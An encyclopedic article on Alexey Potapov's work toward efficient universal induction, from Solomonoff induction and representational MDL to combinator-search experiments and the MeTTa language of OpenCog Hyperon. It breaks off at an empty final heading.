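# Alexey Potapov: universal induction, OpenCog Hyperon and the safety of general AI

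## Who is Alexey Potapov, and what problem in AGI does he set out to solve?

Alexey Potapov (Алексей Потапов) is a Russian computer scientist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to learn and act across arbitrary tasks rather than in one fixed domain. He came to the subject from computer vision. He later joined SingularityNET, the AI organisation that Ben Goertzel co-founded, and became a main designer of its programming language, MeTTa. Most of his research seeks to combine the generality of a theoretical ideal learner with the speed of practical learning systems. The ideal learner can discover any regularity a computer could generate, but nobody can run it. Practical systems run fast, but in Potapov's view their design prevents them from discovering most regularities.

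Potapov took a degree in astronomy and mathematics in 2002, a PhD in 2005 and the higher Russian doctorate in 2008, according to an older biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*. Until 2014 he ran a computer-vision laboratory at the Vavilov State Optical Institute. He also taught at ITMO, a technical university in St. Petersburg. The Org's *Alexey Potapov* lists him as associate professor there from 2006 and professor from 2010 to 2019, while Underline's *Alexey Potapov* lists him as teaching there as a professor since 2007. Both profiles also list him as lecturing at St. Petersburg State University from 2013, until 2018 according to The Org and 2017 according to Underline. In the same years he led AIDEUS, a project aimed at safe AGI, with Sergey Rodionov, who in 2013 also worked at an astrophysics laboratory in Marseille. RankDBLP's *Alexey Potapov* lists their joint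 papers from 2012 to 2020. Sources agree that Potapov now works at SingularityNET but differ on his title. The Org lists him as Chief AGI Officer since March 2018 and Underline as head of the AGI Lab, while a July 2026 paper gives his affiliation as the SingularityNET Foundation, without a title.

### The ideal learner

Potapov starts from universal induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. How likely is it to print a given string a? A particular program of l bits turns up with probability 2^(−l), so the answer has one such term for every program that prints a:

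P(a) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p for which U(p) = a

No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding one. Short programs contribute the most to the sum. The length of the shortest is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(a), which is low when the string has a pattern. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

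Prediction uses a wider sum, M, which includes every program whose output begins with the data so far. The probability that y comes after x is then M(xy)/M(x). Suppose that a 20-bit program continues 010101 with more alternation, and that the shortest program that breaks the pattern takes 30 bits. The first has about a thousand times (2^10) the weight of the second, but the second stays in the sum and later data can increase its share. Potapov (2018) reproduces Solomonoff's guarantee for this method in a set of conference slides, *Universality and efficient inference*. If some computable source Q generates the data, the expected squared errors over an endless sequence add up to at most K(Q) × (ln 2)/2, which is about 35 for a source whose shortest program is 100 bits long.

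Program lengths depend on U, which theorists call the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine alters the complexity K by at most a constant. The theory mostly ignores such constants, but they matter a good deal in practice. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, worked with combinatory logic, a miniature language whose programs are strings of rewriting symbols. They used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate programs, to search for short expressions that print a row of zeros. With only the two basic symbols S and K (plus the digits), the search needed rows of up to 80 zeros before it found expressions that go on printing zeros without end, and then in only about 27 percent of runs. Potapov and Rodionov then added four more symbols, all definable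 from S and K. The search now found an endless program on every run, from a shorter row, within a few tens of iterations. The extra symbols did not expand what could be learned, but they made the right program shorter and so easier to find.

Marcus Hutter turned the predictor into an agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and fits the history so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In his abstract of 2000, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Hutter calls this "a parameterless theory". That is nearly right, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, which is a parameter.

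No computer can carry out any of this. To know that a program is the shortest for a string, one must rule out all the shorter ones, and no general procedure can tell which of those will never halt. One can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has produced the string so far. This estimate eventually reaches the true value, but one can't tell when it has. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) therefore calls Kolmogorov complexity computable in the limit. Solomonoff's sum has infinitely many terms and the same halting problem, and AIXI needs such a sum for every course of action it might take. Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, caps the length and running time of the programs it considers, which makes it computable but hardly more usable, since each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates.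 In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) put the number of alternative models for a single image of more than a million bits at far above 10^100000.

### Universal but slow, fast but narrow

That 2012 paper is the clearest statement of Potapov's programme. Its target is the cognitive architecture, a design for a mind built from interacting parts such as memory, perception, attention and planning. This was then the main approach to AGI. Potapov and colleagues quote a 2008 paper in which Hart and Goertzel hoped that good components, well integrated, might add up to general intelligence. That paper described OpenCog, whose successor Potapov now helps to build.

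They object to the learning algorithms inside the components. Each algorithm searches a restricted family of models, so it cannot find a regularity outside that family however much data it gets. For example, a learner that only counts which symbol follows which cannot discover that a sequence lists the primes. They argue that a system made by joining several such learners inherits the limits of its parts.

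Potapov and his colleagues expect AGI to differ from cognitive architectures in the way that computers differ from the automata that preceded them. A clockwork figure that writes and one that plays the flute each embody a single algorithm, and joining the two would only produce a more elaborate clockwork. Computers became possible once mathematicians had the idea of a universal machine, which can run any algorithm it is given. Potapov and his colleagues doubt that studying the brain alone would supply the comparable idea that AGI needs, since nobody could have asked about the brain's algorithms before there was a theory of algorithms.

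They criticize the universal models almost as strongly. With infinite computing power, anyone could play perfect chess by brute force, without being clever. They write that most architectures fall as far short of universality as the universal models do of efficiency. They choose to make a universal model more efficient, but grant that adding universality to an architecture might also work.

The universal models also have faults apart from the computing power they need. When two AIXItl agents play rock-paper-scissors many times, the one with more computing power can work out the other's moves and win. The weaker agent loses because it always takes the move with the highest expected reward, and a stronger opponent can compute a move chosen by a fixed rule. An agent that picked its moves at random would draw on average against either of them. Potapov and colleagues argue this point without demonstrating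 it, and their argument requires an opponent powerful enough to simulate the agent. They reply that this is the normal case, since the environment always has more computing power than the agent inside it. Choosing moves at random also helps only if the randomness is real, because a pseudo-random generator is another short program that the opponent can discover.

Another fault is that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself, must first prove that the change will increase its future reward. An agent that learns from experience can seldom prove this. Potapov and colleagues also object to AIXI's fixed reward function, and this objection leads into their views on safety.

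They call a hypothetical universal agent without these faults "ideal minimal intelligence" and reason about it, rather than repairing the faults themselves. Such an agent would begin with almost no assumptions about its surroundings and would improve its own methods as it went. It would eventually become efficient, but the time this takes is a problem that faster hardware would not remove. The agent would have to act repeatedly in the real world to find out what to optimise, and might have to repeat the whole of evolution.

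### Faculties of mind as shortcuts

The agent's designers would spare it that history by building in what evolution has already found. Potapov and colleagues call this the "cognitive bias", by which they mean prior assumptions and search heuristics that help a universal learner learn quickly in our world, not the systematic error that the term refers to in psychology. The bias may be so large that it almost hides the universal core, as long as it never excludes a hypothesis and only makes some less probable or slower to reach.

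Perception is their best-developed case. An ideal agent would look for one program to explain everything it has ever sensed, which is infeasible. Cutting the sensory history into pieces and explaining each separately is feasible but wasteful, because every piece then has to describe the same regularities again. The solution is to extract what the pieces have in common and use it as background knowledge for all of them. They call this shared background a representation. Potapov had already developed a principle for choosing one, representational MDL, from his work on computer vision.

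Planning saves effort in a similar way. A planner keeps and adjusts the results of its earlier search, while a brute-force player rebuilds the search tree at every move. People also plan distant steps as coarse actions and near ones in detail. Potapov and colleagues concede that they have no general theory of where these coarse actions come from. Designers specify them by hand, which is not adequate for AGI.

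The ideal agent has no memory in the ordinary sense either, only a raw record of its past from which it would rebuild its model of the world at every moment. Storing each model and retrieving it later takes less computation. They suggest that the psychologists' division between semantic memory (general knowledge) and episodic memory (particular events) may follow from this, with representations in one store and the data they describe in the other. Attention is a way to ration computation, and even the simplest universal problem-solvers ration it to some extent when they divide running time among hypotheses. An agent also saves computation if it expects minds around it and can take over models and strategies through language, because it need not work out each person's behaviour from scratch.

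This research programme is attractive because it gives each faculty a job that one could in principle measure in computation or experience saved. But the argument has a weakness. Potapov and colleagues say they will show that cognitive functions add efficiency to the ideal minimal intelligence and no new capability, yet that agent is a placeholder defined as having no faults. If a faculty did add a capability, one could always reply that the ideal agent should already have had it. The paper contains no worked mathematics, which Potapov and colleagues left to later papers.

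### The dilemma restated in 2018

By 2018, deep learning had become the dominant method in AI. In his slides from that year, Potapov asked his earlier question about deep learning and every rival approach. Of Sigma, an architecture that builds all its faculties from one kind of probabilistic graph, he asked, "Cool… but wait, what problems are solvable?" His verdict was a little softer than in 2012. He now said that an approach that does not even try to treat efficient universal induction in technical terms is "most likely doomed" to produce another narrow AI.

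Potapov calls deep learning "Turing-incomplete", unable to represent arbitrary regularities. He sees a trend towards universal induction in networks with an external memory, but says gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn, is not enough to find algorithms. In probabilistic programming, one writes a model as a program with random choices and an inference engine fits it to observations. Potapov already counts this as a form of universal induction, but its usual sampling methods do not scale. He considers better reference machines and better search "still not enough", and takes the same view of specialization, which makes a general procedure faster for one fixed part of its input. He ends by proposing to join an extended probabilistic language to OpenCog, which by then he credited with a Turing-complete way of representing knowledge. He had started from universal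 induction in 2012 and was now also working from existing AI systems.

### Can narrow parts make a universal whole?

The boldest sentence of the 2012 paper is that "no combination of non-universal (weak) cognitive functions" will yield universal intelligence. Taken as a claim about components, it is false, and the universal machine is itself the counterexample. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and a tape, and neither is universal alone. The two symbols in Potapov and Rodionov's own experiments make the same point in miniature:

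K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

K can only discard arguments, while S copies and rearranges them without discarding any. Together they can express every computable function. For example, S K K x reduces to K x (K x) and then to x, so S K K is a function that returns its input.

The claim is more plausible as a statement about what a system can *learn*, which is how the surrounding argument reads. If restricted learners run once each in a fixed order, the whole system stays restricted. But other arrangements can remove the restriction. A learner that can master only finite tables of rules is not universal, but with a tape to read and write, it can learn the table of any Turing machine. Potapov conceded this in a 2018 remark about networks with external memory.

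Language models have since sharpened the distinction between being able to run any program and being able to find the right one. They generate one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and take their own output back as input. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that this loop is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, even when the network is untrained and its weights are random. So "Turing-incomplete" no longer fits this kind of deep learning. But according to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), training on next-token prediction cannot by itself implement Solomonoff's method, because it fits the probabilities in the supplied data and not a mixture of programs weighted by length.

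Potapov's latest experiment lies on this line between computing and learning. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, Potapov (2026) had language models find their way through small mazes they could not see, with only a sentence of feedback after each move. The hardest mazes were five cells by four, with rivers that swept the player along in an unknown direction and pits that dropped it somewhere else. Four lighter models solved at most 3 percent of these, about the rate of a player moving at random. GPT-5.5 solved about 30 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40 percent. When Potapov had the models write themselves notes before each move, these figures rose to 60 and 70 percent. He made only a few runs with these two models, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones.

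Potapov takes the jump as a sign that the models do not build a map internally while predicting their next move, even though they have already read enough to work it out. The jump also counts against the strong form of his 2012 claim, since the same network did twice or nearly twice as well once it could write notes. The four lighter models could not make use of notes, and solved none of the mazes even when allowed to write them.

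## How does he propose to make universal induction practical?

Potapov worked on this mainly with Sergey Rodionov. A brute-force search for a program of l bits must check about 2^l candidates, so removing one bit from the program halves the work. Potapov and Rodionov tried to shorten programs by letting many pieces of data share one description and by giving the learner a better programming language. They also trained fast procedures to replace part of the search.

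### A shared description

Their method for sharing descriptions builds on the minimum description length principle (MDL). By this principle, the best model m of some data a is the one that minimises

l(m) + K(a | m)

Here l(m) is the length of the model in bits, and K(a | m) is the length of the shortest description of the data for someone who already has the model. Suppose the temperature rises by about a degree a day. A straight line is a short model, and each day's small deviation from it takes only a few more bits. A curve through every point would leave no deviations, but describing the curve would take more bits than it saved. In practice, engineers who apply MDL design a coding scheme by hand for each task. This makes the search fast but restricts it to a narrow family of models.

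Representational MDL (RMDL) makes the coding scheme part of what the learner has to find. Potapov introduced it in 2008 to compare ways of describing images, and Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, applied it to universal agents. They define a representation of a collection of strings as a program S that can rebuild each string from that string's own description. The best representation is the one that minimises

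l(S) + K(a₁ | S) + K(a₂ | S) + … + K(aₙ | S)

Suppose ten strings share a pattern that takes 30 bits to state, and each string needs 20 more bits of its own. Ten separate programs would each repeat the pattern, so each would take 50 bits, for a total of 500. Stating the pattern once in a shared S reduces the total to 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 bits.

The effect on the search is much larger. An agent that looks for one program to produce all ten strings at once faces about 2^230 candidates, because it has to try every combination of the parts. If, for each candidate S, it looks for each string's description separately, the ten searches add up instead of multiplying, and the total is 2^30 × (10 × 2^20) candidates, or about 2^53. Ten unrelated searches for 50-bit programs would take just as long but leave the agent with nothing to reuse. Once it has S, an eleventh string of the same kind takes only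 2^20 candidates, about a million. Still, 2^53 is about 10^16, a lot of work for ten strings that contain 50 bits of information each.

The ten descriptions may share regularities. Potapov and Rodionov therefore treat the sequence of descriptions as new data, describe it with a higher-level representation, and add further levels as long as they help. An agent needs these higher levels to predict anything, because if the pieces were truly independent, the earlier ones would give it no information about the next.

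Building the levels one at a time from the bottom is fast, but it fixes each level before considering the ones above it. A reader who identified each letter before looking at the word would misread some smudged letters that the word would have made clear. Searching all the levels together would give the shortest total description, but it takes too much computation. As a compromise, Potapov and his co-authors borrow adaptive resonance from Stephen Grossberg's theory of neural networks. The system keeps several candidate models at each level, and candidates on different levels support or suppress one another until a consistent set remains. The total description length determines how much support each candidate gets.

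A computer-vision system receives its data already divided into images, but an agent's sensory history has no such divisions, and Potapov and Rodionov admit that their way of dividing it is not universal. Dividing the history reduces computation but makes the full description of the environment longer, and RMDL counts only the length in bits. They propose to base a later version on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

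They have no equivalent criterion for choosing the coarse actions, such as "open the door", with which an agent could plan ("such criterion is now absent"). The agent chooses its actions and need not predict them, so how well a representation compresses them is irrelevant. A set of coarse actions is useful only if it leaves fewer sequences to search, and a criterion would have to include how much computation the search takes.

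### A language that fits the task

In the combinator experiments of 2013, adding four symbols to the basic set of S, K, 0 and 1 made programs that output endless zeros much easier to find. Each candidate program is a tree of symbols. A genetic algorithm swaps random branches between trees, deletes or changes parts of them, and keeps the programs that are short and come closest to the target string. Potapov and Rodionov used a population of 2,000 programs, which usually settled within 500 generations.

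The program that the enlarged set made easy to find is SWW(B0). It uses the earlier rule for the symbol S (unrelated to the representation S above), which turns S x y z into x z (y z), and two new rules:

W x y → x y y

B x y z → x (y z)

The program then runs as follows:

1. S W W (B 0)
2. W (B 0) (W (B 0)), by the rule for S
3. B 0 (W (B 0)) (W (B 0)), by the rule for W
4. 0 (W (B 0) (W (B 0))), by the rule for B

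The expression inside the outer brackets of line 4 is the same as line 2, so it produces another zero and another copy of itself, forever. With 01 in place of 0, the same program prints 010101 without end.

The extra symbols helped because they allow a shorter program, which leaves fewer candidates. The endless-zero programs that the search found with the basic set have nine symbols, while SWW(B0) has five. Counting every way of placing the brackets, there are about 375 million nine-symbol expressions over the four basic symbols, but only about 460,000 five-symbol expressions over the enlarged set of eight. The drawback is that the extra symbols double the options at every position, so a nine-symbol program that needs none of them becomes 2^9, or 512, times rarer among expressions of its length.

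The harder strings in Potapov and Rodionov's paper show both effects:

| Target string | S, K, 0, 1 | The same with I, C, B and W |
|---|---|---|
| 010101… | Endless program in under 10% of runs, from more than 80 digits | Endless program found reliably in 50–100 generations |
| A random block of 25 digits, then its first 20 again | Exact program on every run, usually with the right continuation | Exact program with the right continuation in about 60% of runs |
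| 0100100010000… | Exact program in under 20% of runs, with the wrong continuation | Endless correct program in about 50% of runs |
| 010011000111… | No exact program | Exact program only when S and K stood for the digits and the search ignored leftover symbols |

Another symbol, Y, repeats whatever follows it forever. When Potapov and Rodionov added only Y to the basic set, the search found Y(01) for the alternating string within one or two generations. But on the string with the repeated random block, the population quickly filled with short, inaccurate programs such as Y(S0011), and they call Y an "anti-heuristic" in this case. They could get a correct endless program only by penalising errors more heavily than their theory allows.

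They conclude that nobody can choose the best set of symbols in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search method. This suggests that a designer can't just pick a good reference machine once. They suggest that the learner should extend its own language by turning any expression that solves several tasks into a new symbol. The pattern SWW(B_) is an obvious candidate, because it solved both the zeros and the alternating string. However, they compared sets they had chosen by hand and left automatic extension for later.

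Other researchers have since built it. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) describes two such systems from 2023. DreamCoder repeatedly compresses the programs it has found into reusable parts, and Stitch chooses the parts by an MDL criterion. The paper itself is about a further difficulty, which is that an agent that learns over a lifetime must choose its new symbols before it knows which tasks will come next.

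### Turning search into recognition

Even with a good representation, an agent has to search for the description of every new item. Specialization is meant to remove that search. A general procedure for computing x^n needs a loop, but if n is always 2, a programmer can replace the loop with x × x. A specializer makes such replacements automatically. Given an interpreter and one fixed program, it produces a compiled version of that program.

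Potapov and Rodionov (2014), in *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization*, apply this to induction. Their search procedure takes a representation S and an item x, and tries one description y after another until S(y) = x. S is a generative model, which produces the item from its description. If S is fixed, one can specialize the search procedure to it. The result is a program S′ that goes directly from an item to its description, and they prove that

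S(S′(x)) = x

and that S′ gives the shortest descriptions in total. S′ is a recognition model, which machine-learning researchers call discriminative. On this view, an image classifier is universal induction with the search done in advance for one kind of data.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a specializer and gives no method for building one. Standard specializers guarantee only a linear speedup, which is far too little to remove an exponential search. Potapov and Rodionov therefore search for the generator S and the recogniser S′ together. The number of candidate pairs is about 2^(l(S) + l(S′)), regardless of the number of strings. In the ten-string example, this is fewer than the earlier 2^53 if the recogniser is shorter than about 23 bits. Once the pair is found, new strings of the same kind need no search.

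They compared this paired search with one that looks for a generator and a separate description of each string. On a set of mirror-symmetric strings such as 159951, the separate search failed completely. The paired search found a recogniser, JKK, that shortens 159951 to 951, and a generator that restores the missing half. Both searches handled strings made of two identical halves in only about a quarter of runs.

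The separate search also had trouble with the seemingly easiest set, ten copies of 11100101. The best solution puts the whole string in the shared part and leaves the ten descriptions empty. The search got stuck with 1110 as the shared part and 0101 as each description, because moving one more digit into the shared part would have meant changing all ten descriptions at once. The paired search, where only the recogniser has to change along with the generator, succeeded. But it failed on many simple-looking sets, especially those with strings of different lengths, such as 00, 11, 000 and 111. Potapov and Rodionov call the method "far from efficient universal induction".

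Complete specialization is impossible in principle for Turing-complete models. If S is a universal machine, a perfect recogniser would go from any string straight to its shortest program and so compute Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do. A fast recogniser therefore has to be restricted or imperfect.

For this reason Potapov wants an agent to have both kinds of model. In *Vision System for AGI*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2018) compare recognition models to reflexes, which are very efficient at a narrow task but of little use outside it. In one experiment they trained capsule networks, which are designed to handle changes of viewpoint better, on eight handwritten digits. Six of the digits appeared at every angle, but 3 and 4 appeared only within 45 degrees of upright. The networks recognised 98 to 99 percent of the 3s and 4s when they were roughly upright, but when they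 were roughly upside down, one version of the network recognised 1 percent and the other 13 percent. The team proposes that the recognition model should suggest interpretations quickly, and the generative model should check them against the image and against what the agent expects to see.

### Learning how to search

If search can't be removed altogether, perhaps the agent can learn to search better. Potapov and Rodionov call this partial specialization in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover* (2018, presented in 2017). In crossover, a genetic algorithm combines two parent solutions into a child, normally by mixing their parts at random. Potapov and Rodionov replaced this step with a neural network that receives both parents and the details of the problem, and generates a child.

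Potapov and Rodionov compared this method with random guessing, an ordinary genetic algorithm, and a network that produces an answer without search. The genetic algorithms were small, for example with 10 survivors and 20 children in each generation. They trained the networks, which had five hidden layers, on randomly generated problems with known answers.

The best method depended on the problem:

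- **Minimising quadratic functions of five variables.** Averaged over 1,000 problems, learned crossover was faster and more precise than ordinary crossover. The direct network gave fairly good answers but could not improve on them.
- **Solving systems of five linear equations.** The direct network failed to learn the task, though it did better than random guessing. Learned crossover needed only a few generations, far fewer than the ordinary algorithm, but its final answers were slightly less precise on average.
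- **Fitting a classifier to 20 points.** Here the direct network was enough. Its classifiers were right 98.45 percent of the time, against 98.37 percent for those from a standard software library. With one hidden layer in place of five, the figure fell to 93.35 percent.

The second result is the best evidence for partial specialization, because search and learning together did what the direct network could not. But Potapov and Rodionov also found that a network with only one parent did about as well as a network with two. The network had learned to improve a solution, and combining two solutions added little. The networks also did badly on problems outside the range of their training. Finding the minimum of a quadratic function requires division, and the networks had memorised and interpolated examples of division without learning to divide.

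These experiments also fall short of universal induction. The answers were short lists of numbers, such as five coordinates, rather than programs. A small change to a list of numbers usually changes the result a little, while a small change to a program can ruin it. The networks trained on parents that were already close to the right answer, which a search for an unknown program would not have at the start.

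### From toy problems to larger ones

Potapov and Rodionov's tests show that a better language or a learned shortcut can make a small search much easier, but they give little evidence of how the benefit grows with the size of the problem. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proved a limit on methods that learn about a candidate program only from its score, as evolutionary search does. In the worst case, the number of candidates they must test grows exponentially with the number of parts that have to change together before the score improves. Under some further conditions, each bit of structure that a designer builds into the search removes at most one bit of searching. If a string's shortest program has 50 bits and the designer supplies 20 of them, about 2^30 candidates remain in the worst case.

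This limits what a better language can do for a single hard problem. But Silva's law applies to each problem separately, while RMDL can reuse a representation across many problems after finding it once. In the ten-string example, the agent has to find the 30-bit pattern only once and can use it on every later string. Potapov's approach can therefore scale if many problems in the world share the same structure, but it helps little with a hard problem unlike any other.

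Silva also proved a result that is related to, but stronger than, the claim that complete specialization is impossible. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, every method that runs in polynomial time misses some strings that have a short, fast program. Fast methods can still solve many cases. Silva's system, starting without a library of earlier solutions, found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, though many of these were duplicates and the solved ones covered 606 of 2,095 distinct targets. One 74.5-bit program produces the first 500 digits of a chaotic sequence from the cellular automaton Rule 30.

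The modern system closest to learned crossover is SOAR, which Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) present in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A language model writes Python programs for each puzzle and revises the ones that fail. It then trains on its own attempts, including the failures, because a program that fails one puzzle correctly solves the different puzzle defined by its outputs.

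Their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 1 percent of the test puzzles with a single program each. With a search of 6,000 attempts per puzzle it solved 14.25 percent, though it stopped improving after about 5,200. After training on searches pooled from all five models in the study, it solved 33 percent with the same number of attempts, compared with 19.9 percent for a version trained only on its own searches. Two more rounds of training on attempts at the test puzzles, without their answers, raised its score from 33 to 36.25 percent. The five models together solved 52 percent. These results are much better evidence for learned search than Potapov and Rodionov had, because the answers are programs in a general-purpose language. But the gains from further rounds of training shrank, and the models had already learned to write code before the experiment began.

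Liao and Gu's CompressARC avoids that head start. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes how it applies MDL to one puzzle at a time, starting from a random network and using gradient descent instead of searching through programs. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set with only 76,000 parameters, at about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. But Liao and Gu describe the network's architecture as heavily engineered, and they designed by hand much of what Potapov's learner would have to find for itself.

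## How do MeTTa and Hyperon carry his ideas forward?

An agent that learns representations and search shortcuts needs a place to store them and a way to choose among them. Potapov's experiments with Rodionov provided neither, and from 2016 he looked for both in cognitive architectures, the approach he had criticised in 2012. At SingularityNET he helped rebuild one of these architectures.

### Knowledge in place of blind search

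*A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures* (Potapov, 2016) starts with a short program in Church, a probabilistic programming language. The program picks x at random from the numbers 0 to 9 and accepts it only if x + 5 = 10. A basic inference engine keeps drawing numbers until one fits, which takes ten draws on average. With a million possible numbers, it would take a million draws. Potapov doesn't think blind search is always bad, since a small child who knows only the basics of numbers would solve the problem the same way. But an older child would know to subtract 5 from 10.

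Some inference engines can already work backwards from a condition like this one and find that x must be 5. Potapov argues that they fail in less trivial cases, where the search needs rules of thumb or facts that are not obvious from the program. No fixed engine can contain efficient methods for every problem, because such an engine would already be a mature AGI. The methods therefore have to be knowledge that the system can add to as it learns. His example is a rule about equations, in which a dollar sign marks a variable:

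`(equivalence (= (+ $A $B) $C) (= $A (- $C $B)))`

The equation x + 5 = 10 matches the first half of the rule if A is x, B is 5 and C is 10. The second half then gives x = 10 − 5, without any search. But the system can find this match only if it can look up the equation and the rule in the same way. Potapov therefore proposes to put the whole program, not just the facts it uses, into something like OpenCog's Atomspace, a store that holds knowledge as linked expressions called atoms.

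He wants the program's random choices to come from stored knowledge too. People asked for a random number might say 7, −10 or pi. They draw on knowing that integers and real numbers are kinds of number and that pi is a real number, rather than running random programs on a universal machine. To get a number, a program in Potapov's scheme follows such links at random until it reaches a value. A sequence is either empty or a number followed by another sequence, so the same method generates sequences of any length, with long ones exponentially less likely. This makes his "cognitive bias" of 2012 concrete, since the links and their weights make some hypotheses much more likely than others.

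The paper is a proposal without experiments. It leaves a large problem unsolved, because a system with a million stored rules must also search them for the useful one. Potapov asks whether knowledge should guide this search too, and what form that knowledge would take, but does not answer.

### Why write a new language?

Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov later connected OpenCog to Torch, a deep-learning library, and found that OpenCog ran far more slowly than the neural networks. Goertzel gives this as one reason for rewriting OpenCog almost from scratch as Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) is a jointly written description of the new system that also contains signed statements by individual contributors, including Potapov.

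Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and organises it as a metagraph, where a link can join any number of nodes and other links, rather than just two nodes as in an ordinary graph. For example, "Ann doubts that Tom is a cat" can be a link from Ann to the link between Tom and cats. Hyperon adds a programming language, MeTTa (Meta Type Talk), whose programs are themselves entries in the Atomspace. Goertzel (2021), in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, credits the first specification to Potapov. Bogdanov, Greg Meredith and Adam Vandervorst later worked with him on a formal definition.

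Goertzel decided in the 1990s that AGI researchers should resist inventing programming languages, because some had spent thirty years on a language and never got to AGI. Potapov replies that every cognitive architecture already has an internal language, so the only choice is how general to make it. Existing languages each suit one approach. Prolog is for logic, Church for probabilistic models and Agda for proofs. Hyperon's designers wanted to combine these approaches in one system.

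If Hyperon's developers had written it as a Python library, like PyTorch, its rules of inference would be Python code, which Potapov calls "not introspectable knowledge". The system could use the rules but could not reason about or improve them. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because coding agents built on language models now routinely read and rewrite Python. MeTTa still has the advantage that one kind of query can retrieve a fact, a rule of inference or a function, and that the system can apply formal rules to all three.

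### How MeTTa works

MeTTa has four kinds of atom. A symbol is a plain name, such as `Socrates`. A variable starts with a dollar sign. A grounded atom wraps something from outside the language, such as a number, a Python function or a neural network. An expression is a list of atoms in brackets, which may include other expressions.

The basic operation is unification, which means finding values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. Suppose the Atomspace contains `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, and a program looks for `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)`. They match if `$x` is `Socrates` and `$y` is `(Mortal Socrates)`, so the program infers that Socrates is mortal. Both the stored entry and the query contain variables here. Potapov found no graph database that supported this kind of matching, which is one reason the team built its own store.

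MeTTa runs programs by means of the same operation. To evaluate an expression, the interpreter searches the Atomspace for an entry that says what the expression equals, puts the result in its place and repeats the search until nothing matches. Potapov's example is addition. Write zero as `Z` and "one more than" as `S`, so that 1 is `(S Z)` and 2 is `(S (S Z))`. Two entries define addition:

```
(= (add (S $x) $y) (add $x (S $y)))
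(= (add Z $x) $x)
```

The upper entry moves one unit from the left number to the right. The lower one ends the process when the left number is zero. The interpreter computes 1 + 1 as follows:

1. It starts with `(add (S Z) (S Z))` and looks for an entry of the form `(= (add (S Z) (S Z)) $r)`. The upper entry fits if `$x` is `Z` and `$y` is `(S Z)`, which makes `$r` equal to `(add Z (S (S Z)))`.
2. It looks for `(= (add Z (S (S Z))) $r)`. The lower entry fits, and `$r` is `(S (S Z))`.
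3. It looks for `(= (S (S Z)) $r)` and finds nothing, so the answer is `(S (S Z))`, or 2.

The two entries are also data that a program can query. Which numbers add up to zero? The function `match` searches a store, here the program's own, for a pattern and returns a result in a chosen form:

`(match &self (= (add $x $y) Z) (Answer $x $y))`

Only the lower entry unifies with this pattern, and the query returns `(Answer Z Z)`, meaning 0 + 0. The programmer wrote no code for subtraction or solving equations.

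This works less well for larger numbers. If the same query asks for a sum of 2, it finds 0 + 2 but misses 1 + 1 and 2 + 0, because those answers require more than one step. The interpreter can chain the steps, since it also evaluates expressions that contain unknowns. For x + 5 = 10, it would then try x = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reached 5, and nothing in the two entries would make it stop there. This is the same blind search as in the 2016 paper. A programmer can now store the rule about subtraction next to the definition of addition, but the system still needs a way to determine when to use it.

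As Goertzel explains, `(= A B)` means that A can be evaluated as B, but not the reverse. An expression may have several results. If a program contains `(= bin 0)` and `(= bin 1)`, `bin` evaluates to both 0 and 1. If nothing matches, the expression stays as it is. In another of Potapov's examples, Fritz is green because he is a frog, and he is a frog because he croaks and eats flies. If a program queries whether Sam is green, MeTTa returns the unanswered question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false".

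Types, which tell the interpreter what kind of thing an expression is, are ordinary entries as well. A program can define a list type that includes the list's length, and MeTTa will work out that a particular list holds two numbers. Programs can also add and remove entries while they run, including those that make up their own code.

This freedom makes programs hard to read. Vandervorst points out that a programmer can rename every symbol in a definition, even the equals sign, and turn a line of arithmetic into what looks like a remark about money. He also describes a developer who used a comma to mean a pair, and whose code broke when `match` began to treat the comma as joining two queries.

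Grounded atoms also limit how far Hyperon can achieve Potapov's original aim. A program can't query the inside of a grounded function as it can a MeTTa definition, so the programmer has to supply a description of it. Hyperon represents neural networks as grounded atoms too. The system can call a network and reason about its output, but it can't reason about the network's weights any more than it could about Python code.

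### What is left of universal induction?

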